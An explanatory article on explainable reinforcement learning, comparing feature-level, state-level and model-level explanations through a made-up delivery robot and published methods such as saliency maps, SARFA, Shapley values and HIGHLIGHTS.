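# Feature-level, state-level and model-level explanations of reinforcement learning decisions

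## What are the three levels at which an agent's decision can be explained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Such agents have beaten professional Go players and controlled robots, and developers use the same technique to fine-tune large language models. Most agents choose their actions with a neural network, and people can't tell why it chose an action by looking at the numbers inside it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to explain these choices.

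Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide explanations of an agent's decisions into three levels. Feature-level explanations identify the parts of the agent's input that influenced a decision, state-level explanations identify the moments in a run that determined its outcome, and model-level explanations describe how the agent's whole decision rule works.

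### How an agent learns to decide

At each time step the agent is in some state, which is the situation at that moment. The agent receives an observation of the state, and each part of the observation (a sensor reading, an object, a patch of pixels) is a feature. The observation can leave out part of the state. For example, a camera may show a person in the corridor without showing that the person is about to leave. The agent picks an action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward, and the cycle repeats. The record of states, actions and rewards in one run is a trajectory, and a complete run is an episode. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a formal description of such an environment, with its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

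The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Some policies assign a single action to each state, while others give every action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the total reward from some point on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to the present return.

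Many agents also estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, builds these estimates from experience. After each step it moves the old estimate some way towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state:

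Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets the size of the correction, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. Over many runs, the value of a success spreads backwards to the steps that led to it. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. An agent trained that way may have no Q-values, in which case explanations that depend on them are impossible.

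An agent's decision is harder to explain than a single classification. Someone who asks why a program labelled a photograph as a cat will usually be satisfied to see which pixels counted, but an agent's action also changes the next state, and the reward that justifies it may arrive much later. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020), Huber, Weitz and colleagues say that delayed rewards and the large number of possible states make agents difficult to analyse. Topin and Veloso argued in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that existing methods, which came from work on classifiers, explained one state at a time and left out the actions the agent could be expected to take next, so a human supervisor could not use these explanations to decide whether to trust the system. Gozlan and Goldman, who work on traffic signals, object in *SPOTting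 the Future* (2026) that methods of this kind miss poor decisions whose effects only build up over time.

### A robot with four states

A delivery robot with made-up Q-values can illustrate the differences between the levels. The robot, also made up, observes whether its battery is high or low and whether a person is ahead. These two features give four states. In each state the robot can Go, Wait or Charge, and it always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

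| Battery | Person ahead | Go | Wait | Charge | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 10 | 8 | 6 | Go |
| High | Yes | −4 | 7 | 5 | Wait |
| Low | No | 2 | 1 | 5 | Charge |
| Low | Yes | −12 | 0 | 4 | Charge |

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives the Q-table as its simple example of a readable policy, because with few states and actions a user can see why the agent prefers an action by looking at the numbers. In this table, the robot goes when the battery is high and the way is clear because going has a value of 10, while the other actions have values of 8 and 6.

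If the robot had a camera, the table would need a row for every possible image, so the agent would have to compute its Q-values with a neural network instead. Even the small table leaves out detail, because each entry combines everything that may follow into one number. A reader can't tell from the −12 how much comes from the danger to the person and how much from the risk of a flat battery in the corridor. Charging delivers no parcel, so its value of 4 in the last row must come from what happens later.

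Now suppose the robot sets off with a high battery and a clear corridor. A person steps out, and the robot waits. The battery runs low while the person is still there, and the robot turns back to charge. Afterwards, with a high battery and a clear corridor, it sets off again and makes its delivery. Someone who watched asks why it turned back.

A feature-level answer would be that the robot charged because its battery was low. It would still have charged if the person had been absent, but it would have waited if the battery had been high.

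A state-level answer would be that the choice mattered more at this moment than at any other in the run. The best and worst actions were 16 points apart, compared with 11 when the person first appeared and 4 at the start and end. This answers "why charge?" only indirectly, since the watcher learns where in the run to look but not what about the situation led the agent to charge.

The model-level explanation is a rule that reproduces all four choices: the robot charges whenever the battery is low, and otherwise waits if someone is ahead and goes if nobody is. The rule omits the person's effect when the battery is low, even though the person's presence lowers the value of Go from 2 to −12.

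### What belongs to each level

Cheng and colleagues define feature-level methods as those that identify which features of the observation most influence a decision. Researchers find these features by altering the input and watching how the output changes, by using the network's gradients, or by building a component into the agent that focuses on parts of the input. State-level methods identify the critical steps in a trajectory, which have a large effect on how well the agent does. Some of these methods learn from recorded runs and have trouble assessing states that aren't in the recordings. Others interfere with the agent while it acts.

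The model level covers the most varied methods of the three. Cheng and colleagues describe it as concerned with policies that explain themselves, such as decision trees and rules that people can read. But they also include research that uses sparse autoencoders to separate a language model's internal activity into more readable parts. Gozlan and Goldman, who adopt the same scheme, add a method that changes the description of the environment step by step until the agent's behaviour fits what an observer expected. All these explanations describe how the policy works, or the problem it solves, rather than singling out one input or one moment.

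Cheng and colleagues have a fourth category, the dataset level, for explanations that trace behaviour back to the training data. For example, the robot might charge when its battery is low because in a few early runs it set off anyway and stopped halfway. One technique, the influence function, estimates how the trained network would change if a single training example were given more weight or removed. Another, the data Shapley value, measures each example's contribution across all possible subsets of the data, which takes a lot of computation. A third hides or distorts parts of the data and measures the effect. Only dataset-level explanations address where the Q-values came from, but it is less clear how a developer can use them. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) discuss a method that records the training moments behind individual decisions,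 and they note that this information alone does not show how to change the training to remove an undesirable behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also report that influence functions perform poorly on language models, possibly because of approximation errors at that scale.

An explanation at any level can be wrong about the agent. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the agent computes or does. For a readable rule, the simplest measure is how often it picks the same action as the agent. The rule above scores four out of four. A shorter one, "charge if the battery is low, otherwise go", scores three out of four, and its one error sends the robot towards a person. For explanations that single out features, states or training data, Cheng and colleagues describe a removal test, in which researchers disable the items that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance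 falls. If two explanations mark the same number of items, the one whose items cause the larger fall when disabled has the higher fidelity. For states in the robot's run, the test replaces the robot's action with a random one. The state-level answer picked the right moment by this test, because a random action when the robot turned back would have lowered its expected return from there from 4 to about −2.7, while a random action at the start would have lowered it only from 10 to 8.

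### Local and global

An older division, still widely used, separates local explanations of one decision or trajectory from global explanations of the agent's general behaviour. *TREX* (2026) presents this division as part of the field's common taxonomy, along with the distinction between intrinsic explanations, where the agent is readable by design, and post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training.

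These three levels do not map neatly onto the distinction between local and global explanations, because a state-level explanation can be either. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) weigh the time steps of an episode by their contribution to the final reward, which makes the method state-level. The weights are the same for every episode, and they call them a global explanation. To get a local explanation, they combine the weights with the correlations between time steps in a particular episode. Cheng and colleagues list EDGE as state-level and global, and another method, AIRS, as state-level and local.

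A policy summary is a small set of selected situations, or a short text, that conveys how an agent generally behaves. The best-known algorithm for making one, *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), selects states in which the choice of action matters a great deal. Although such summaries are made of single moments, *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) counts them as global explanations because they describe the policy rather than justifying a particular action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon et al., 2022) does the same. Selected states can also be used in local explanations. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies "strategic states" that act as intermediate goals, and in domains with many states it looks for them only within a fixed distance of the agent's current state.

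Feature-level explanations can also be global. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists six works that describe a policy by applying SHAP, a standard method for scoring each feature's influence, over a whole episode or many episodes. A crude version for the robot is to count how often switching a reading changes its choice. Switching the battery reading changes it in all four states and switching the person reading in only two, so the battery matters more often over the robot's whole behaviour. Conversely, a rule for the whole policy gives a local explanation when applied to one case, such as "the battery is low, therefore charge". It is therefore best to treat an explanation's level, meaning what it consists of, separately from its scope, meaning how much behaviour it covers.

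### Other ways to divide the field

Saulières observes that researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy. Surveys can classify the same methods quite differently. Milani and colleagues divide the field by the part of reinforcement learning that an explanation draws on. Feature importance covers the immediate context of an action, "learning process and MDP" covers influential training experience and components of the environment such as the reward, and the policy level covers long-term behaviour. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (an action, a sequence of interactions or the policy) and then by how they explain it.

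| Method | Cheng and colleagues | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (highlighted input images) | Feature level | Feature importance | Action level |
| EDGE | State level | Learning process and MDP | Sequence level |
| Decision-tree policies | Model level | Feature importance | Policy level |
| Influential training experience | Dataset level | Learning process and MDP | Policy level |

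A decision tree represents the entire policy, but each path through it also lists the features that led to one action. Milani and colleagues classify trees by how they explain single actions. Saulières acknowledges that trees do this but classifies them by the policy they represent, arguing that the readable policy is the main product and the explanation of an action follows from it.

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) separates the explanation target, which is the thing to be explained, from the explanation source, which is the information used to explain it. Saulières sorts explanations by target, while Cheng and colleagues sort mostly by source, so their state level can include both an account of one episode and an account of an agent's general habits.

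The division by Milani and colleagues shows what a developer has to prepare in advance. Explanations that draw on the reward or the training process generally need extra information or extra learning during training, whereas many of the other kinds can be produced for an agent that already exists. The division's weakness is that it has no separate category for decisive moments, so it places EDGE among methods that split the reward into parts. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also object that the categories overlap, since a policy written as a program counts as feature importance even though it also explains long-term aims. They prefer to divide by agent model, reward, state and task, which gives the reward its own category.

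Saulières counts 176 works at the policy level, 90 at the action level and only 13 at the sequence level. He suggests that the sequence level has so few because the field was influenced by research on explaining classifiers, which explains either a single decision or the whole model and has no equivalent of a sequence. That seems plausible, but the policy-level count needs some care. By his own description, about 30 of those works did not have explanation as their main aim. Another 21 are summaries built from selected sequences or critical states, and anyone who sorted by source would move them next to EDGE. The shortage is therefore more in explanations of particular runs than in methods that use important moments. Of the 13 sequence-level works, four look for the important elements of a run, and six compare it with a run that might have happened instead.

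Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys, including Saulières's, and found a similar distribution, with 192 works on policies, 105 on actions, 11 on trajectories, 17 on learning and 3 on the agent's objectives. They argue that all five groups leave out recurring behaviour. Their example is a music service that plays the same song, "The Final Countdown", for one request in ten. No single play needs explaining, because the song itself is fine, and an explanation of the whole policy would hide the problem among everything the service does well. They propose to define a behaviour as any function that assigns a number to a policy, such as the probability of playing that song, and then to ask why the number is high. They have not yet built a method to answer that question, but they have worked out how three existing methods could be adapted to it.

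## What does a feature-level explanation tell, and when does it mislead?

When the delivery robot turned back to charge, the feature-level explanation was that its battery was low. Anyone can check this by hand because the robot has only two readings and four states. An agent that plays a video game receives thousands of pixels at every step, and its neural network combines them in ways nobody can follow, so researchers need a procedure that scores each feature. They have devised several, which measure different things and give conflicting results even for the robot.

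### Blurring part of the picture

The simplest procedures alter the input. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used one on agents that play Atari games from the screen image. At each step the agent's network produces a score for every possible action, which sets how likely the agent is to choose it, and an estimate of the return to come. To measure how much one spot on the screen matters, the researchers blur the current frame around it:

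I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the original frame and A is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask, strongest at the chosen spot and fading to zero around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result, I′, looks like the original except near the spot. The network then processes both versions, and the saliency of the spot is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π stands for the list of action scores. In words: subtract the new score of each action from the old one, square the differences, add them up and halve the total. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction and colour the frame according to the results. They make a second map in the same way from the estimated return.

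They chose to blur the spot because covering it would add something new to the screen. A grey square over the ball in Pong hides the ball, but it also adds edges and a colour that the network may react to. A blur mostly makes the ball's position less certain.

Gradient methods don't need these trials, because they compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. This is quick but requires access to the network's internals. Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to interpret, because the changes with the largest effect on the network often look unlike anything that could appear in the game. Integrated gradients, a refinement, adds up the gradients between a neutral baseline input and the real one. If the agent has a built-in attention component that weights regions of the image, researchers can display those weights as a map. Cheng and colleagues caution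 that feature-level methods often explain low-level features rather than high-level decisions.

The robot's readings have only two values, so we switch a reading instead of blurring it, and use the Q-values as action scores. With a low battery and a person ahead, Go, Wait and Charge have Q-values of −12, 0 and 4. Switching the battery to high changes them to −4, 7 and 5, which gives S = ½(64 + 49 + 1) = 57. Removing the person instead changes them to 2, 1 and 5, which gives S = ½(196 + 1 + 1) = 99. By this measure the person matters more than the battery, even though the robot would charge with or without the person. Almost all of the 99 comes from the change in Go's Q-value, although the robot would not choose Go in either case.

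### Tying the score to one action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found the same fault in saliency maps for chess. In one position, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap black's queen and rook. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it from the board changes the value of every move, so the older methods highlight it. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal would merely make a different move more attractive.

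Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the agent's Q-values. It starts by converting them into shares that add up to one:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The first ingredient is specificity. This is the fall in the chosen action's share when the researcher removes the feature, turning state s into s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

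The other ingredient, relevance, concerns the actions that the agent did not choose. The method leaves out the chosen action â, computes the shares of the rest before and after the removal, and measures how far apart the two sets are with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. It then converts D into a number K that equals 1 when nothing has changed and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients:

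K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low if either input is low, so a feature scores high only if removing it lowers the agent's preference for the chosen action in particular and leaves its relative preferences among the other actions about the same.

For the robot, SARFA gives the battery a score of 0.93 and the person 0.06. Switching the battery to high cuts Charge's share from 0.98 to 0.12. Removing the person cuts it only to 0.94, and raises Go from a very poor alternative to the better of the other two actions. These scores agree with common sense, but they depend on the units of the reward. If we divide all the Q-values by ten, the robot makes the same choices but the scores become 0.27 and 0.21, because the exponential function is sensitive to the size of the gaps between Q-values. SARFA scores are therefore hard to compare between agents with different rewards.

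Puri and colleagues tested their maps by giving forty chess players fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map. With maps from two earlier methods, they solved 41% (Greydanus and colleagues) and 25% (Iyer and colleagues), so a poor map can be worse than none. *Explain Your Move* describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures. The test measured whether a map of Stockfish's move gave a useful hint about the solution, and a player could use the hint without learning anything about how Stockfish works. SARFA did poorly in a later user study, which is discussed with the other experiments on understanding.

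In another test, three strong players marked the pieces that mattered in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the older maps did. This is evidence that the maps look sensible to experts, but weaker evidence that they show what the agent relies on. An agent may rely on pieces that no expert would mark, and a faithful map would then score badly.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square mattered. Some removals create positions that could never occur, such as a board without a king, and they had to rule these out by hand. The method also tests only one feature at a time. If the robot had two battery sensors and either was enough to make it charge, switching either one alone would not change its decision, so both would appear irrelevant.

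### Dividing the credit

Shapley values deal with that last problem by testing features in every combination. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. The idea is to let the players join one after another, record how much the payoff rises when each one joins, and average over all possible orders. When features take the place of players, the credit of feature i is

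φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of features, v(C) is the payoff when only the features in the set C are known, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The credits add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Shapley proved that no other rule has this property while also giving equal credit for equal contributions and combining consistently when two games merge. A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.

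The mathematics does not specify the payoff. Researchers had often run the SHAP software on an agent's value estimates and read the result as an explanation of its behaviour. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that this is a mistake. Their later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), separates three payoffs. Behaviour is the probability of the chosen action. The outcome is the return the agent gets if it has to act without some of its features. The prediction is an estimate of the return, made by someone who sees only some of the features while the agent sees them all.

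For the robot with a low battery and a person ahead, take the probability of Charge first, and suppose that all four states are equally common. Knowing nothing, we would expect it to charge half the time, since it does so in two states out of four. If we know only that the battery is low, the probability is 1. If we know only that a person is ahead, it is still one half. With both facts it is 1. So:

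φ(battery) = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ(person) = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

The predicted return gives a different answer. The best action is worth 10, 7, 5 and 4 in the four states, an average of 6.5. The average is 4.5 over the two low-battery states and 5.5 over the two states with a person. The present state is worth 4:

φ(battery) = ½(4.5 − 6.5) + ½(4 − 5.5) = −1.75

φ(person) = ½(5.5 − 6.5) + ½(4 − 4.5) = −0.75

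The two credits add up to −2.5, which is 4 minus 6.5. The person now receives some of the credit, because meeting someone lowers the robot's expected return whether or not it changes what the robot does.

To explain the outcome, we can compare the returns the robot would expect if it had to act in this state without some of its readings. With neither the battery nor the person reading, it acts as it does on average, going a quarter of the time, waiting a quarter and charging half, for an expected return of −1. With only the person reading, it waits or charges with equal probability and expects 2. With the battery reading, it always charges and gets 4, with or without the person reading. Taking the return after each action from the Q-table is exact as long as the robot does not come back to the same state. The battery reading is credited with 3.5 of the increase from −1 to 4, and the person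 reading with 1.5. The person reading gets some credit because it would keep the robot from driving into someone if the battery reading were missing.

| Measure, for a low battery and a person ahead | Battery | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Change in all action scores (Greydanus and colleagues) | 57 | 99 |
| SARFA | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Shapley value for choosing Charge | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value for the outcome | 3.5 | 1.5 |
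| Shapley value for the predicted return | −1.75 | −0.75 |

The rows use different units, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Even in this tiny example, "What mattered?" has no single answer. The rows for SARFA and for choosing Charge are the relevant ones for explaining why the robot charged. The −0.75 in the last row does not mean that the person made the robot less likely to charge.

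Beechey and colleagues give cases where this mistake is worse. In a small grid world, the best move is north from every square, so an agent doesn't need to know where it is. Shapley values for the predicted return still give its vertical position −0.5 in the bottom row, because squares there are further from the goal. The opposite happens in noughts and crosses. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets zero credit, including the two with opposing marks that force the player to block. Shapley values for the outcome give those two marks the most credit.

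### What the agent would do without a feature

All these calculations require a guess about how the agent would act without some of its input, because a trained network expects complete input. Beechey and colleagues average over the states that fit the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. When features are correlated, this method can credit a feature the agent ignores. In their example, a car follows the arrows on road signs and ignores the distances. It meets two signs on its route, one with an arrow to the right and 10 miles, the other with an arrow to the left and 2 miles. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the sign, so each gets a credit of 0.25 for the turn.

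The same can happen to the robot. Suppose people mostly appear when the battery is low, so the robot spends 40% of its time in each of the states "high, nobody" and "low, person", and 10% in each of the other two. The person's credit for Charge then rises from 0 to 0.15 and the battery's falls from 0.5 to 0.35, even though the robot's policy has not changed.

The SHAP software instead fills in missing features as if they were independent of the rest. This gives zero credit to a feature that the agent never uses. But it can also create impossible inputs, such as a sign with a right arrow and 2 miles, and a network's output for such inputs may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own method for this reason, though they leave the choice to the user. That choice could reasonably depend on whether the user wants to know what the agent uses or what its choices reveal about the situation.

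Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because n features have 2ⁿ combinations and each combination requires an average over all the states. The largest exact calculation that Beechey and colleagues report is for Minesweeper on a board of 16 squares, with about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes larger problems practical by training models to estimate the values for many inputs at once, including while the agent is still learning.

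Averaging many of these local explanations doesn't produce a global one either. Beechey and colleagues prove that, in explanations of behaviour and of predictions, each feature's average credit over all the states the agent visits is zero. For the robot, the battery reading adds 0.5 to the probability of charging in the two low-battery states and subtracts 0.5 in the other two. A developer who wants an overall ranking of features has to ignore the signs of the credits or pick out particular states. Outcome credits don't cancel like this, but Beechey and colleagues are unsure what the average of those credits would mean.

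### Faults that feature scores helped to find

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could expose an agent that does well for the wrong reason. They added a few "hint pixels", which encoded the move a strong agent would make, to the top of the screen in three Atari games. They trained one group of agents to imitate the strong agent with these hints, and a control group with random hint pixels. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them, highlighting the hint pixels only for the first group.

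They then showed 31 university students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, and asked which had the more robust strategy. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Without saliency maps, 11 students (35.5%) picked the control agent and 15 picked the agent that relied on hints. With saliency maps added to the same videos, 18 (58.1%) picked the control agent and 8 the other. In each round, five couldn't tell. Before seeing the maps, 21 students said the agent that relied on hints mainly looked at the ball. Afterwards, 21 said it mainly looked at the hint pixels.

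This is good evidence that the maps can help people notice such a flaw, but the test was easy. The flaw was in a fixed corner of the picture that had no other purpose, and the researchers knew it was there. Every student also saw the plain videos first, and there was no comparison group that watched the plain videos twice. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students failed to pick the control agent.

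A feature-level explanation helped developers at the games company NetEase find a real programming error. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes computer-controlled fighters in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that attacked twice before using a special skill, where an expert would use the skill straight after the first attack. The developers computed SHAP scores for the moment of the second attack and found that the main reason for not using the skill was an input that marked it as unavailable. This led them to the error. After an attack, the game's interface failed to register that the fighter was standing on the ground, so it blocked the skill. After the developers fixed this, the agents learned the expert sequence.

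In both cases, knowing which input mattered was nearly enough to find the problem, because the fault was in the input itself. The hints should not have been on the screen, and the skill should have been available.

### Stories about saliency maps

People usually want to conclude more than a feature-level explanation shows. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents. They reviewed 90 papers and, from 11 of them, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour in Atari games. In every claim, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation. One author wrote that an agent playing a racing game "celebrates in advance" when about to reach its target, because the map shifts from the cars to the mileage counter. Another wrote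 that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute such a claim.

Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. For two of these, the researchers changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they suspected that the agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went past it. Greydanus and colleagues gave no such evidence for their claims about their strong agents. One claim was that their Pong agent pays little attention to the ball because the game is so predictable that it can repeat a memorised sequence of moves. That may be right, but their method blurs only the current frame, and the agent has a memory, so it could also be following the ball from earlier frames.

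Atrey and colleagues tested such explanations with Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can move objects and change the score. They argue that these changes make a better test than blurring pixels, because the altered screen still shows a possible state of the game. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and made saliency maps by three methods, which blur pixels, compute gradients, and hide whole objects.

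They first tested the popular explanation that Breakout agents learn to make a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The map for their agent was bright around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended on the position on the screen, so the tunnel alone could not explain it.

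In saliency maps of Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in the game. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. The agent's reward differed across these changes, mostly because it died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its level in the normal game. Across the three saliency methods, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29.

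The last test concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed brighter in the video when they were close to the player. That would fit an agent that tracks nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had little correlation with distance for the object-hiding method and a weak correlation in the expected direction for the blurring method (−0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies). But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, brightness did not change consistently.

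Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring and forming hypotheses, but don't explain behaviour on their own. The experiments cover two agents and two games, so they can't establish how often explanations drawn from saliency maps are wrong. They also don't show that the maps themselves were false. In Amidar, the agent played worse when the score changed, so the map correctly marked the score as important. And an agent might really aim at tunnels, but only on the side of the screen where it usually makes them. The map of a single frame looks the same whether or not the agent has this limit, so someone has to change the game to find out.

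### Do high-scoring features matter to the agent?

The removal test is a more basic check of fidelity. *XRL-Bench*, by Xiong and colleagues, automates versions of it for seven methods in six games. One version replaces the highest-ranked features with zeros and counts how often the agent still chooses the same action, which should be rare if the ranking is good. Another does the same with the lowest-ranked features, where the action should usually stay the same. *XRL-Bench* averages both results over different numbers of masked features.

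In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, the results for the perturbation methods were poor:

| Method | Same action with top features masked | Same action with bottom features masked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP (fast approximation of Shapley values) | 19% | 66% |
| Integrated gradients | 20% | 62% |
| SARFA | 39% | 36% |
| Perturbation saliency | 38% | 35% |

A random ranking would give about the same figure in both columns, so SARFA and perturbation saliency did no better than chance here. They also did worse than the gradient methods on Breakout images. But in Dunk City Dynasty, a basketball game with 520 features, they did better on most of the fidelity measures. When the lowest-ranked features were masked, the agent kept 71% of its decisions under SARFA's ranking and 49% under DeepSHAP's.

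Xiong and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Lower scores mean greater stability. In Cart Pole, a balancing task, integrated gradients scored 14 and DeepSHAP 21, while SARFA scored 54 and perturbation saliency 55. Two nearly identical situations could therefore get quite different explanations. The order changed again in the basketball game, where SARFA was more stable than DeepSHAP.

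These comparisons favour the gradient methods in one respect. For methods that give features negative as well as positive scores, Xiong and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the features and reported the better result. SARFA and perturbation saliency give only positive scores, so their features were ranked in only one way. Replacing a reading with zero is also a crude way to remove it, since zero can be an informative value, such as a speed of zero.

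TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed themselves and NetEase used to find its bug, did best in the masking tests on games with numerical inputs. The method trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then computes Shapley values for the trees. Its explanations therefore describe the trees, and they hold for the agent only as far as the trees behave like it. Because the rankings vary so much between games, developers would do better to run the masking tests on their own agent than to rely on a method's reputation.

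### What a list of features leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful score doesn't describe how the agent uses a feature. The battery would score 0.5 whether the robot compared its charge with the distance to the charger or had memorised two cases. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't show causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, though people tend to read both into them. They made a similar mistake in their 2023 work, where they accidentally swapped the credits for a taxi's two coordinates and interpreted the incorrect numbers, which they corrected two years later. The numbers had seemed reasonable because they had looked at only some of the combinations that go into each value.

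A feature-level explanation also leaves out the agent's goals. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from saliency maps that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts. When they checked the reward, they found that an agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it, so the agents had little reason to learn to track ghosts. From the maps alone, this looks like a failure of perception. Similarly, the robot may charge because charging earns a reward or because a flat battery would end the delivery, and the feature scores would be identical. Reward decomposition, which splits each Q-value by type of reward, can distinguish these two reasons.

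Finally, these scores explain one decision at a time. The outcome credits include the future only as a single expected return, which does not show events such as a parcel arriving late or a person having to step aside. Even a list of the features behind every decision in the run would not show that turning back was the decision where a wrong choice would have reduced the robot's return most.

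## What does a state-level explanation tell, and when does it mislead?

The robot's decisive moment, when it turned back to charge, is easy to find in a table with four rows, but a real episode may have thousands of steps. Researchers mainly find such moments by comparing the agent's Q-values for different actions, training a model to predict the return from recorded runs, or replacing some of the agent's actions and measuring how much its performance drops.

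### Gaps between Q-values

Amir and Amir based HIGHLIGHTS on the idea that a moment is important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot. A driver in a city who misses one turn can take the next and lose little time, but missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the Q-value of the best action minus that of the worst.

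The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes this gap at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips, each showing an important state with the steps just before and after it. Once the summary is full, a new state's clip replaces the one with the smallest gap only if the new state's gap is larger. In experiments on a version of Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

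The most important moments in a game are often alike, so all five clips may show similar scenes. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it only if the new state is more important. If the robot's summary already has a scene with a low battery and a person ahead, an identical scene can't replace a less important scene of a different kind. The basic version is still a common baseline. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025), which describes agents' behaviour in text, compares against it in a user study.

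Other researchers compute the gap differently. Huber and colleagues subtract the second-best Q-value instead of the worst. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, subtract the average Q-value under some default policy. If the default is to act at random, the result is the return that the agent can expect to lose by taking one random action. For the robot, the three measures give:

| State | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Loss from one random action |
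|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery, person ahead | 16 | 4 | 6.67 |
| High battery, person ahead | 11 | 2 | 4.33 |
| Low battery, nobody ahead | 4 | 3 | 2.33 |
| High battery, nobody ahead | 4 | 2 | 2 |

All three measures rank the state with a low battery and a person ahead highest, because both alternatives to charging are clearly worse there. Their rankings of the other states differ. With a high battery and a person ahead, going would be disastrous but charging would be nearly as good as waiting, so this state comes second by the two measures that include the worst action and joint last by the gap to the second-best. With a low battery and nobody ahead, no action is disastrous, but charging is 3 points better than the next choice, so this state comes second by the gap to the second-best. The two states with nobody ahead tie at 4 on the gap between the best and worst actions, but the loss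 from a random action is larger with a low battery, because the middle action is almost as bad as the worst one and lowers the average.

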